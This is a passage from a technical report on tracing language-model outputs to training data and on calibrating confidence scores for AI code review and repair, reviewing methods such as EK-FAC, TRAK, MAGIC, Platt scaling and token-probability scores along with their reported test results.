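The same error changes the ranking. The influence function ranks (1,3) as the most influential point, but retraining shows that it is (2,2), which supplies four of the six units of curvature. In a data set of millions, each example usually supplies a tiny share of the curvature, so the error nearly disappears for single removals, but it can return for groups. The predictions for removing (1,1) and (2,2) add up to a rise of 0.278 in the slope, but a line fitted only to (1,3) has a slope of 3, a rise of 1.667.

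A large influence also doesn't mean that a training example is wrong. The point (1,3) could be a typing error or the only real outage in the records.

### Why the calculation is hard for language models

A language model's loss isn't quadratic, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the derivation holds only roughly. The formula also leaves out the order of the training examples, which matters. Size is another problem, because a model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. One gradient takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the method needs a gradient for every training example.

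One answer is to approximate the curvature. EK-FAC, a widely used method, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature mainly with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices together have about 34 million.

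Researchers also compress the gradients. TRAK and TrackStar multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter but roughly preserves how it compares with other gradients. A layer's gradient is a sum of products of its inputs and its output gradients, so the software library in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can store those two factors instead, without losing any information. For a text of 128 tokens and the same 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that means storing about 1 million numbers instead of 17 million.

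Other methods follow the training run, since an example's effect depends on when it was used and on the training that followed. TracIn compares gradients at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC calculates how the final output depends on each example through every update in the run. AdamW-influence also tracks an example's effect through later updates, and accounts for how AdamW, a common training algorithm, scales them.

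These methods need records of the training run. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on their open-source attribution library, points out that model families such as Llama and Qwen come with only the final weights. Outsiders can therefore use MAGIC or SOURCE on their own fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set), but not on the original training.

Researchers can also run the calculation backwards, by training the model briefly on the output and measuring which training texts it then predicts better or worse. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the query and the training example in the influence formula doesn't change the result. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two copies of the model, train one towards the output and the other away from it for ten steps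 each, and rank the training texts by the size of the difference in loss between the copies. This avoids a separate gradient comparison for every training text, but both copies still have to process the whole training set for each output. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't separate texts that encouraged the output from texts that discouraged it.

### Checking attributions by retraining

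Researchers can test the estimates on models small enough to retrain. They may retrain with one example removed at a time, or train on many random subsets and compare each model's loss on a query with the summed scores of the examples in its subset. Either way, they usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the results in the right order and about 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the actual one.

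Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, trained it another 400 times on random subsets, and attributed 50 test passages to training data. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the effect on 64 other passages. The table gives the correlation, followed by the time needed to attribute all 64 on one Nvidia B200, a high-end AI chip, excluding training time.

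| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85, 19 min | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, samples of each gradient | 0.76, 28 s | 0.64, 103 s | 0.63, 170 s |
| MAGIC | 0.83, 21 min | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 14 min | 0.28, 7.8 hours | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 7 min | 0.40, 57 min |
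| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 5 min | 0.37, 6 min |

The sampled version of AdamW-influence seems to offer the best balance of accuracy and computing time, though some of the researchers who tested it also developed it. The test also used only about 65,000 tokens of training data and 16 updates, so the times would be much longer for a realistic data set. EK-FAC's correlation on GPT-2 is 0.66 here and 0.26 in Quirke and colleagues' test, so a method's accuracy figure means little without the details of the test.

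A check that takes less compute is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest and retrain once. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity. They used MAGIC to score each token. Retraining without the top 10% raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Berdoz and colleagues tested their reverse method in the same way on small models trained on old books. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that it ranked highest for a generated text, then retrained the model from scratch. This raised the loss on that text more than removing the passages found by TrackStar or by two kinds of text search. They had the resources to do this for only four generated texts.

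Removing the top items on a list tests them as a group, so it can't show that each one mattered. It can also underrate a correct attribution if other documents contain the same information. If fifty past reviews make the same point about timeouts, deleting one may change nothing, even though the model learned the point from all of them.

### Recovering sources that researchers planted

Another approach is to teach a model something it could have learned from only one set of documents, then test whether an attribution method finds those documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. Some documents described made-up functions that always return the same value, and others gave rules for sending objects to one of two queues. The researchers varied the number of documents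 per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with 50 documents, a method's score was the share of those documents that appeared in its top 50 results.

Most gradient methods scored poorly. On the functions, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. Yu and colleagues then added decoys, single lines that copied the wording of the test question but described a different function, and TRAK's score fell to almost zero. On the queue rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

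When they looked at scores for individual tokens, they found that a few held most of the evidence and the rest of the document buried it. The standard loss made this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then:

gradient of standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), is an alternative loss whose gradient points in the same direction as that of the standard loss. At p = 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth as large. A model becomes confident about the tokens it has learned well, so the standard method gives the least weight to the words that best express the planted fact.

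Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting that included decoys and had 50 documents per fact, this raised the score of the simplest method, a plain comparison of gradients, from 0.01 to 1.00. Across six methods and all settings, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

They checked the changes on a separate fact-tracing data set by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. The largest removal lowered the model's accuracy by 30% with EK-FAC's original ranking and by 46% with both changes. For TRAK, the new loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points on this data, so the evidence for token selection is weaker than for the new loss. It is also unclear how many tokens to keep when the true source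 is unknown. The main set of comparisons took about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 100 days on a single GPU.

Plain keyword search did well throughout, without using the model. Yu and colleagues used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Each invented function had a unique name, so a search for the name found the right documents. Real code is full of distinctive names too, so keyword search may be hard to beat at finding past changes that mention the same function, although it would not distinguish changes that caused an outage from those that didn't.

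Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to remove this shortcut. They trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They also wrote look-alike versions that kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but deleted or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions. The best of eleven search methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, averaged over plain and disguised questions. A ranking model they trained on answers with known sources did so 52.2% of the time.

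A software team rarely has answers with known sources to train a ranking model on. The model also searches for a document that supports the answer, and doesn't estimate how the answer would change if that document had been missing from training. But look-alikes are a realistic problem for code. An earlier change to the same timeout may share nearly all its words with today's change but have been harmless because nobody had added the retry yet.

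### How far the methods agree

If attribution methods identified the same training examples, users could worry less about which method to choose. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's embeddings, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned each model on five data sets, one of them made up of coding problems, and ranked 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and data set.

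Gradient methods and embedding methods produced almost unrelated rankings. Schoenegger and Roth also used an easier test, predicting from one method's scores which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it passed 65% only for shared words and embeddings, which both measure how similar the texts are.

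Even the higher figures need careful reading, because the researchers fitted a separate predictor for each output, and a predictor could reverse the order if that worked better. Two methods can therefore do well on this test even when, for some outputs, one ranks the documents in nearly the reverse order of the other. That may be why plain gradient methods and the version that used the Hessian predicted each other well, although their full rankings hardly agreed.

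Such methods may pick up on the format of an answer. In one comparison of a gradient method with keyword search, the five documents that each method ranked closest to a coding problem had the same format as its answer, a block of code with no introduction. Only one of the documents was directly relevant to solving the problem.

That is the closest any of these studies comes to code review. Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement and did not test which method was right, and the other studies used encyclopedia text, books, invented facts and general web data. None tests whether training-data attribution can find the examples behind a review comment or a release risk score. The general results suggest that anyone who claims a tool can do this for a large model should have to prove it, preferably by retraining a smaller model on the same kind of data.

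### What a team can do without the weights

Teams that buy a review tool usually have neither the model's weights nor its training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies attribution without the weights, mainly by training a substitute model on the same data and tracing that model's outputs to training examples instead. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even if it was a different size. It failed when the architecture was different, even if the researchers could query the original and train the substitute to imitate its answers.

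They also got useful scores from untrained models. This could save a lot of computing, but it suggests that the scores partly reflect the data and the architecture rather than anything a particular model learned. The random-subset test doesn't separate these two sources. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't evaluate attribution for one specific trained model, because it relies on the behaviour of many retrained ones.

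Tracing a recommendation to training data requires access to that data, which the buyer of a commercial tool usually does not have. A team that fine-tunes the vendor's model on its own past reviews has part of it. The team could train a substitute model on those reviews and estimate which ones mattered most, but the results would strictly describe the substitute and would not cover the vendor's training.

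Similarity search over the team's own history is easier and needs no help from the vendor. The risk is in how the tool presents the results. About two changes in a thousand cause outages, on the estimate from Meta given earlier. If changes similar to today's are ten times as risky as average, then about one in fifty of them caused an outage. A tool that shows only the nearest outage will nearly always find one, and it will look alarming. Showing the twenty most similar changes with their outcomes would be fairer, under a heading that calls them similar changes and not reasons for the score. (A warning that a file has caused outages before is different again, because it reports a fact that the risk model may use directly as an input.)

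If the tool retrieves documents for its prompt, the team can ask the vendor for a log of what it retrieved, which shows whether the model had access to a particular document. Because retrieved documents are part of the prompt, the team can also use input attribution: running the review again without a document can show whether it affected the recommendation. Unlike training-data attribution, this takes minutes and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

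### Rules linked to the reviews they came from

A team can also record the source of advice from the start, so that nobody has to trace it later. GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company, does this with Kleene, a review tool that developers run on their own changes before a colleague sees them. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes how old review comments become rules.

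A language model discards comment threads that are too specific or have little value. For each remaining thread, a model reviews the original code change with the human comment hidden, and has up to three attempts to make the same point. A model drafts and tests a rule only if every attempt fails, and the system records which thread the rule came from. When Kleene later comments on new code because of a rule, it names the rule. The company can then trace the new comment to the rule, and usually the rule to the original thread.

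The researchers tracked the rules over 65 days of use. The company had collected 3,579 threads and deployed 544 rules, of which 464 had at least one chance to apply during that period.

| Stage reached | Rules | Share of 464 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a chance to apply | 464 | 100% |
| Named in at least one draft comment | 259 | 56% |
| Named in a comment that the tool did not withhold | 195 | 42% |
| Named in a comment with a recorded code change | 94 | 20% |

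In 180 cases, they could link an old thread to a later comment that led to a recorded code change. In 122 of these, the account that ran the later review had taken no part in the original discussion, so the rules reached people who hadn't seen the earlier advice. The records don't show why 205 rules were never named. They may never have been relevant, or the model may have missed them or correctly ruled them out.

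The link between a rule and a review was a weak guide to what the reviewer had said. For 12 rules, Asada and colleagues examined the 56 clauses that later comments gave as reasons. Only 2 were explicit in the original thread, 38 added conditions or steps to something in it, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. A language model classified the clauses, and one of the researchers checked the classifications and agreed with them for 11 of the 12 rules. The researchers chose rules that had produced both visible and withheld comments, so the 12 were not a random sample.

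In one case, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and a maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule kept this suggestion and added an explanation of how the resource use of loops and external calls grows with the number of items. Two months later, Kleene used the added explanation to criticise an error notification inside a loop. The advice may have been good, and the developer's code did change. But anyone who accepted it believing that an experienced colleague had once given the same advice would have been mistaken, because the colleague's comment was about limiting the number of IDs.

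A count of how often Kleene names a rule is also hard to interpret. Of 79 further comments that named one of the 12 rules, 45 asked for no change, and 27 of those 45 stated that the rule applied. In some cases the code already met the rule's aim, and in others the comment postponed the work. The name is also only the model's report of what it relied on, and the records don't show which rules it opened.

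Asada and colleagues ran a small experiment to find out what the rules contribute. They built 20 code changes around five rules and had a model, Claude Opus 5, review each change with no extra information, with the original thread in the prompt, or with the rule. Ten of the changes contained a problem the model should report. In five others, an exception written in the rule applied, so the model should not have asked for what the rule normally requires.

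| Information in the prompt | Problems fully reported (of 10) | Unwanted requests where an exception applied (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Original review thread | 8 | 4 |
| Rule written from the thread | 10 | 2 |

The original thread clearly affected the output. One thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. With that sentence in the prompt, the model flagged variables named "bk" and "phone_num", which it had not flagged before. The rules did slightly better than the threads, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers could see the rules when they designed the cases.

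Listing exceptions is a plausible advantage of a written rule, because a reviewer commenting on one change has little reason to say when the advice wouldn't apply. The exceptions are also the part a model is most likely to have made up. Asada and colleagues recommend comparing each rule with the review thread it came from. A tool that stores the link to that thread could let developers do the same by showing the reviewer's words beside the rule.

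## Confidence scores and tests of their calibration on code

A developer who can trace a review comment to an old thread still doesn't know how likely the comment is to be right. A calibrated confidence score gives that likelihood. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated score satisfies:

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Few comments have exactly the same score, so researchers can't check calibration at every value. Instead, they group comments by score, usually into ten equal intervals from 0 to 1, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its comments that were correct.

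### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of comments in group k, N is the total, aₖ is the share that were right and cₖ is the average confidence. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the comment was right and 0 if it was wrong:

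Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100 comments. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right. The 0.9 group is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.2, and the 0.6 group has no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. For the Brier score, the 0.9 group contributes 42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² = 15.0 and the 0.6 group contributes 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 9.6. Dividing the total of 24.6 by 100 comments gives a Brier score of 0.246.

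Sixty-six of the 100 comments are right. A tool that gave every comment a confidence of 0.66 would have an ECE of zero and a better Brier score than this reviewer, but a developer couldn't use it to decide which comments to read first. Recalibration, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed for it, improves the Brier score slightly more and still gives the two groups different scores.

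| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 comments, 0.6 for 40 | 0.12 | 0.246 |
| 0.66 for all 100 | 0 | 0.224 |
| 0.70 for 60 comments, 0.60 for 40 | 0 | 0.222 |

The reviewer's Brier score has two parts. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy contributes 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024, which recalibration removes. The remaining 0.222 depends on how well the scores separate right comments from wrong ones, and changing the confidence assigned to the two groups cannot reduce it.

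Because the constant score is such a simple baseline, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) reports a skill score, the proportion by which a method improves on the constant's Brier score. The reviewer's raw scores have a skill of −0.10 and the recalibrated ones 0.01. Perfect predictions would have a skill of 1, and weather forecasters conventionally look for at least 0.05. Gros and Devanbu also warn that recalibration sometimes pushes nearly all the scores to the same value, which makes the tool useless even though its ECE is excellent. Counting how many of the ten intervals contain any scores is an easy way to check for this.

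Even the skill of 0.01 may be due to chance. The accuracies of the two groups differ by 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points. A team would need about 400 checked comments to be fairly sure that the 0.9 group was more accurate. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, since a group with a true accuracy of 90% would almost never have only 42 correct comments out of 60.

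### Where the scores come from

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can record the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and combine them into a confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, though some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. The score also measures only how predictable the text was to the model, and predictable code can be wrong.

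Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works with any service. But the model generates that number like the rest of its text, and it need not match how often the model is right. A related method shows the model its finished answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to the reply "true", or the share of "yes" replies over several attempts.

Confidence scores can also come from agreement among samples. If four out of five reviews of the same change report the same bug, the comment about it gets a score of 0.8. This method requires running the model several times, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

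A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether code is correct from a model's internal state, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Probes add little delay, but training them requires many labelled examples. They also require access to a model's internal state, though that model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the code.

### Turning a score into a probability

None of these scores is a calibrated probability to begin with. The usual correction is Platt scaling, which passes the raw score s through a logistic curve:

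confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + β))

Logistic regression fits w and β to past outputs that someone has already checked. For the 100 review comments, w = 1.47 and β = −0.48, which change a raw score of 0.9 to 0.70 and leave 0.6 at 0.60. Even a raw score of 1 would become only 0.73, because the reviewer's most confident comments were often wrong.

Temperature scaling is simpler and fits one number instead of two. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, but it can fit noise in a small sample. A coarse rating out of 10, like the one from Meta's automated reviewer, could be calibrated with a table of how often each rating proved right.

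### An early system for diagnosing cloud incidents

In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to calibrate confidence in the root causes that a language model suggests for cloud service failures. The model works from the incident report and similar past incidents, and even experts find its answers hard to judge. GPT-4's suggestions were right 43% of the time, and those of older models 22% to 31%. Wrong suggestions could look as sensible as right ones. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. GPT-4 suggested outdated firmware as the cause, but it was actually a fault in the code that assigns processor numbers.

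Their system used GPT-4 again, as a judge, and needed only the text of the suggestion. It retrieved about 15 similar incidents, then asked GPT-4 whether they provided enough evidence to judge the new one and how it rated the suggested cause. For each question, GPT-4 wrote several analyses before answering, and the system averaged the answers. The researchers then used 2,000 incidents with known causes to fit the cut-off points that converted the two averages into a confidence score.

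On 3,000 further incidents, the ECE for GPT-4's diagnoses was 0.08. Leaving out the question about evidence raised it to 0.16, and using the ratings directly as probabilities raised it to 0.26. The question helped because GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low when the past incidents provided little evidence.

GPT-4 also judged which diagnoses were correct, by comparing them with the causes that engineers had recorded. Because the same model produced the diagnoses, assigned their confidence scores and graded them, any systematic error in its judgment could have made the calibration look better than it was. People checked only the diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.8, and judged 86% of those clearly or very similar to the true cause. This supports the high scores, which matter most to an engineer in a hurry, but the evidence for lower scores depends on GPT-4's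 grading.

Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but later studies of code still rely on the confidence that models report, repeated sampling, and a final correction to the confidence scores, fitted to cases where the model's output has been checked.

### One doubtful token in a long repair

When a model repairs code, it copies most tokens from the original, so an average of token probabilities can easily hide low confidence in the few tokens that involve a real choice. Suppose a repair has 100 tokens. The model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one, a choice between ">" and ">=", a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.982, compared with 0.990 if all 100 tokens had a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to small values, is 0.974, and the minimum is 0.2.

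*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the minimum makes a better score. It used 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The models repaired 777 bugs and 1,041 security vulnerabilities that a static analysis tool (which checks code without running it) had flagged, and revised code in response to 900 review comments.

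For bugs and review comments, the strictest test was whether the result matched the developer's own edit exactly, apart from spaces. The best model's results matched for 40% of the bugs and 52% of the comments. Exact matches were too rare to study for vulnerabilities, so one test there was whether the tool stopped raising alarms.

On bug repair, the scores of right and wrong repairs typically differed by 0.13 to 0.26 with the minimum, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 for most models with either average. After Platt scaling, the simple average put every repair in a single interval for five of the 14 models, and the geometric mean did so for three. For the other models, the averages covered two or three intervals. The minimum covered five to nine. The averages' ECE was still often as low as the minimum's, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a score separates right repairs from wrong ones.

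Lin and colleagues also questioned the use of one calibrator for every case. Suppose a model gives its edits a confidence of 0.7 for both formatting and design requests, but is right 90% of the time on formatting and 50% on design. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the score is calibrated overall but too low for formatting requests and too high for design requests.

They therefore grouped similar cases automatically, based on the raw confidence and an embedding of the code, the request and the model's edit, and fit a separate Platt curve to each cluster. Most models had 3 to 13 clusters. Cases that belonged to no cluster either went through the general calibrator or kept their raw scores. The table gives the range across the 14 models, always using the minimum token probability.

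| Task and test of correctness | Calibrators | ECE | Brier score | Intervals covered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, exact match | One | 0.04–0.07 | 0.11–0.20 | 5–9 |
| | One per cluster | 0.02–0.05 | 0.10–0.20 | 5–9 |
| Vulnerability repair, no alarms | One | 0.03–0.07 | 0.19–0.25 | 1–5 |
| | One per cluster | 0.02–0.07 | 0.19–0.25 | 2–6 |
| Review comments, exact match | One | 0.06–0.21 | 0.09–0.25 | 2–7 |
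| | One per cluster | 0.06–0.16 | 0.10–0.22 | 3–10 |

With a single calibrator, two models' scores collapsed into one interval on vulnerability repair, and the ECE and Brier ranges leave them out.

Clusters helped most with review comments, where they lowered the ECE for 11 of the 14 models. CodeLlama-70B, the most accurate model on this task, was right 52% of the time, so a constant confidence of 52% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The geometric mean with one calibrator did worse, at 0.33. The minimum with one calibrator also scored 0.25, and the minimum with clusters improved this to 0.22.

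The same comparison makes the vulnerability results look weaker than their ECE suggests. Llama-3.1-70B silenced the alarms 73% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.73 would have a Brier score of about 0.20. The minimum token probability had a low ECE of 0.05, but its Brier score was 0.19, so it would have given a developer very little help in deciding which repairs to trust.

The gains from clustering are probably somewhat overstated, because Lin and colleagues seem to have chosen the cluster settings using results on the test cases. They found that 20% to 40% of the test set was enough to choose the settings for review comments, but a team would still have to check 180 to 360 recent examples. Each new edit also has to pass through an embedding model with 8 billion parameters.

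### When a low probability is not a warning

A model may give a token a low probability because several choices would be equally good. If a reviewer asks for a clearer variable name, the model might divide its probability evenly between "timeout_ms" and "timeout_millis". The minimum token probability then can't be above 0.5, though either name would satisfy the reviewer. Static analysis warnings allow fewer choices. One warning in the study's data was that a cookie's "Secure" attribute should be true instead of false, which leaves essentially one possible edit.

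This may explain why, on review comments in the same study, the two averages ranked right and wrong edits better than the minimum did, although the minimum was easier to calibrate. Lin and colleagues tried to discount harmless choices by giving more weight to tokens that strongly influenced what the model wrote next, but this made little difference.

Exact match also makes calibration harder to interpret, because it counts "timeout_millis" as wrong if the developer wrote "timeout_ms". A low probability then correctly predicts a mismatch with the developer's edit but doesn't indicate whether the model's edit is good.

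The averages may also have failed partly because scores bunched between 0.97 and 0.99 need a very large w to spread them out, and the standard software penalises large weights. Lin and colleagues mention this conflict. Stretching the averages over a wider range before fitting the curve would be a simple way to test how much of the minimum's advantage comes from the score and how much from the fitting.

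A team might use such a score to suppress doubtful edits. For CodeLlama-70B on review comments, no edit received a confidence above 0.24 with the averages, so a team could not set a useful threshold. With the minimum and clusters, thresholds up to 0.90 worked roughly as intended. But the method needs token probabilities, so it generally can't be used with commercial models that return only text. The models tested are also much smaller than the leading ones, and Lin and colleagues ask others to repeat the work on larger models.

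### Marking the doubtful lines

A developer can't tell where to look from a single confidence score for a long piece of code. Gros and Devanbu tried to estimate the probability that each line and each token needs an edit. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write functions for 1,775 programming problems, which GPT-4o solved 46% of the time and the Qwen model 34%. For each failure, they used two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, to look for the smallest patch that would pass the tests, and they counted the lines it changed as wrong. When no patch worked, they compared the code with a known solution if there was one, and otherwise dropped the problem.

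The probes worked on code from either model. A Qwen model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters processed the finished code, and the model's internal state for each token was compressed to 32 numbers. The largest value of each number across a line's tokens then went into a logistic regression. The table gives the skill scores for lines that GPT-4o wrote. The last column covers only problems from popular GitHub projects, the most realistic of the four collections.

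| Source of the confidence | Raw skill | Skill after Platt scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | Skill on GitHub projects after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five more samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Stated confidence for each line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
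| Probe, 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Only the probes did better than a constant prediction before Platt scaling, as expected, since the researchers had trained them on labelled lines. For the GitHub column, they trained the probes on the other three collections, and the probes lost most of their advantage. Agreement among samples, which needed no training beyond the Platt curve, did best on GitHub. Stated confidence worked very well on one set of short textbook-style problems, with a skill of 0.36, but was nearly useless on the GitHub projects, so a team that chose a method from the short problems alone would have chosen badly for its real work.

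A method can also improve its pooled score by recognising which collection a problem came from, because GPT-4o failed far more often on some collections than on others. This is less useful than finding bad lines, and it gives no advantage in the GitHub column.

The minimum token probability did badly here, although it had worked well on whole repairs. Gros and Devanbu found that, after Platt scaling, using the minimum instead of an average made hardly any difference. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a line has few tokens, so an average is less likely to hide a low probability. Another is that writing a new function involves many more free choices than repairing an old one, which makes a low probability weaker evidence of a mistake. No experiment has compared the two settings directly.

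Probes applied to GPT-4o's code also can't reveal anything about GPT-4o's internal state, because they read a different model's internal state. A highlighted line means that similar code often needed editing, so it would be inaccurate to label the highlight as GPT-4o's uncertainty. The distinction may not matter to a developer deciding where to look, and earlier research that Gros and Devanbu cite suggests that programmers benefit from seeing which tokens will probably need editing.

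### Confidence in the security of generated code

Models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated in tests of code security. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 solutions to 100 Python tasks prone to security mistakes. They counted code as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood an attack. In a separate prompt, they asked each model how likely its code was to be secure.

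| Model | Secure code | ECE | Brier score | Insecure code with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 34% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 38% |

The last column is a share of all the code, secure or insecure. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, is the newest that any of these calibration studies tested, and its figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's. Changing the randomness of the models' output barely changed the ECE of their stated confidence. Token probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.8 for the two models that provided them.

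Part of this overconfidence may come from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The prompt told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the scoring counted code that failed them as insecure. Suppose 20% of the code works and 90% of the working code is secure. The correct answer to the question is then 0.9, but it will look overconfident because only 18% of the code will count as secure. Siddiq and colleagues found that calibration improved when they kept only the working code, which fits this explanation.

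One method in the study, called sampling-based consistency, had an ECE of zero, but this result is not trustworthy. The method set the confidence for each task to the share of the task's 20 solutions that passed the security tests, so the score uses the test results it is supposed to predict. A developer with one new piece of code and no tests couldn't calculate it. The agreement method that Gros and Devanbu used instead compares the samples with each other and runs no tests.

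Calibration was far worse when the models had to repair real vulnerabilities in existing projects. On 125 such tasks in C, Java, PHP and Python, the ECE was 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.72 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Between 70% and 83% of all patches were insecure and had a stated confidence of 0.8 or more. The paper gives two different sets of ECE figures for the short Python tasks, both much lower than these. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the increase to dependencies between files. This is probably part of the reason, but the models were also writing patches instead of new functions and working in more languages.

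### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't necessarily help a team choose which predictions to act on. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied this with seven models trained to classify code: CodeBERT, RoBERTa, GraphCodeBERT, StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models predicted whether C functions were vulnerable, and whether and how programming contest submissions would fail. The study compared 13 measures of uncertainty before and after three kinds of recalibration.

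The researchers measured usefulness by rejecting the least confident predictions first and averaging the accuracy of the rest over every possible number of rejections. CodeBERT classified about 63% of the vulnerability cases correctly. Ranking its predictions by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels, gave an average of about 0.75, clearly better than random rejection. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.13 to 0.02, but the average stayed at about 0.75.

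This was inevitable because Platt scaling with a positive w, like any other strictly increasing function, keeps predictions in the same order. The ten most confident predictions are the same before and after. Isotonic regression can create ties, because its curve has flat steps, but it can't move a bad prediction below a good one that originally scored lower. Separate calibrators for clusters can change the order, because they can lower the scores of one kind of case relative to another.

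A measure can therefore have a very low ECE and still rank predictions poorly. On the contest submissions, recalibration reduced the ECE of one measure for CodeBERT from 0.72 to 0.001. Yet across the seven models, the average accuracy with measures of that type was only 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for the best alternatives. Rathnasuriya and Yang conclude that teams should check both calibration and ranking before using a score to decide which predictions to accept.

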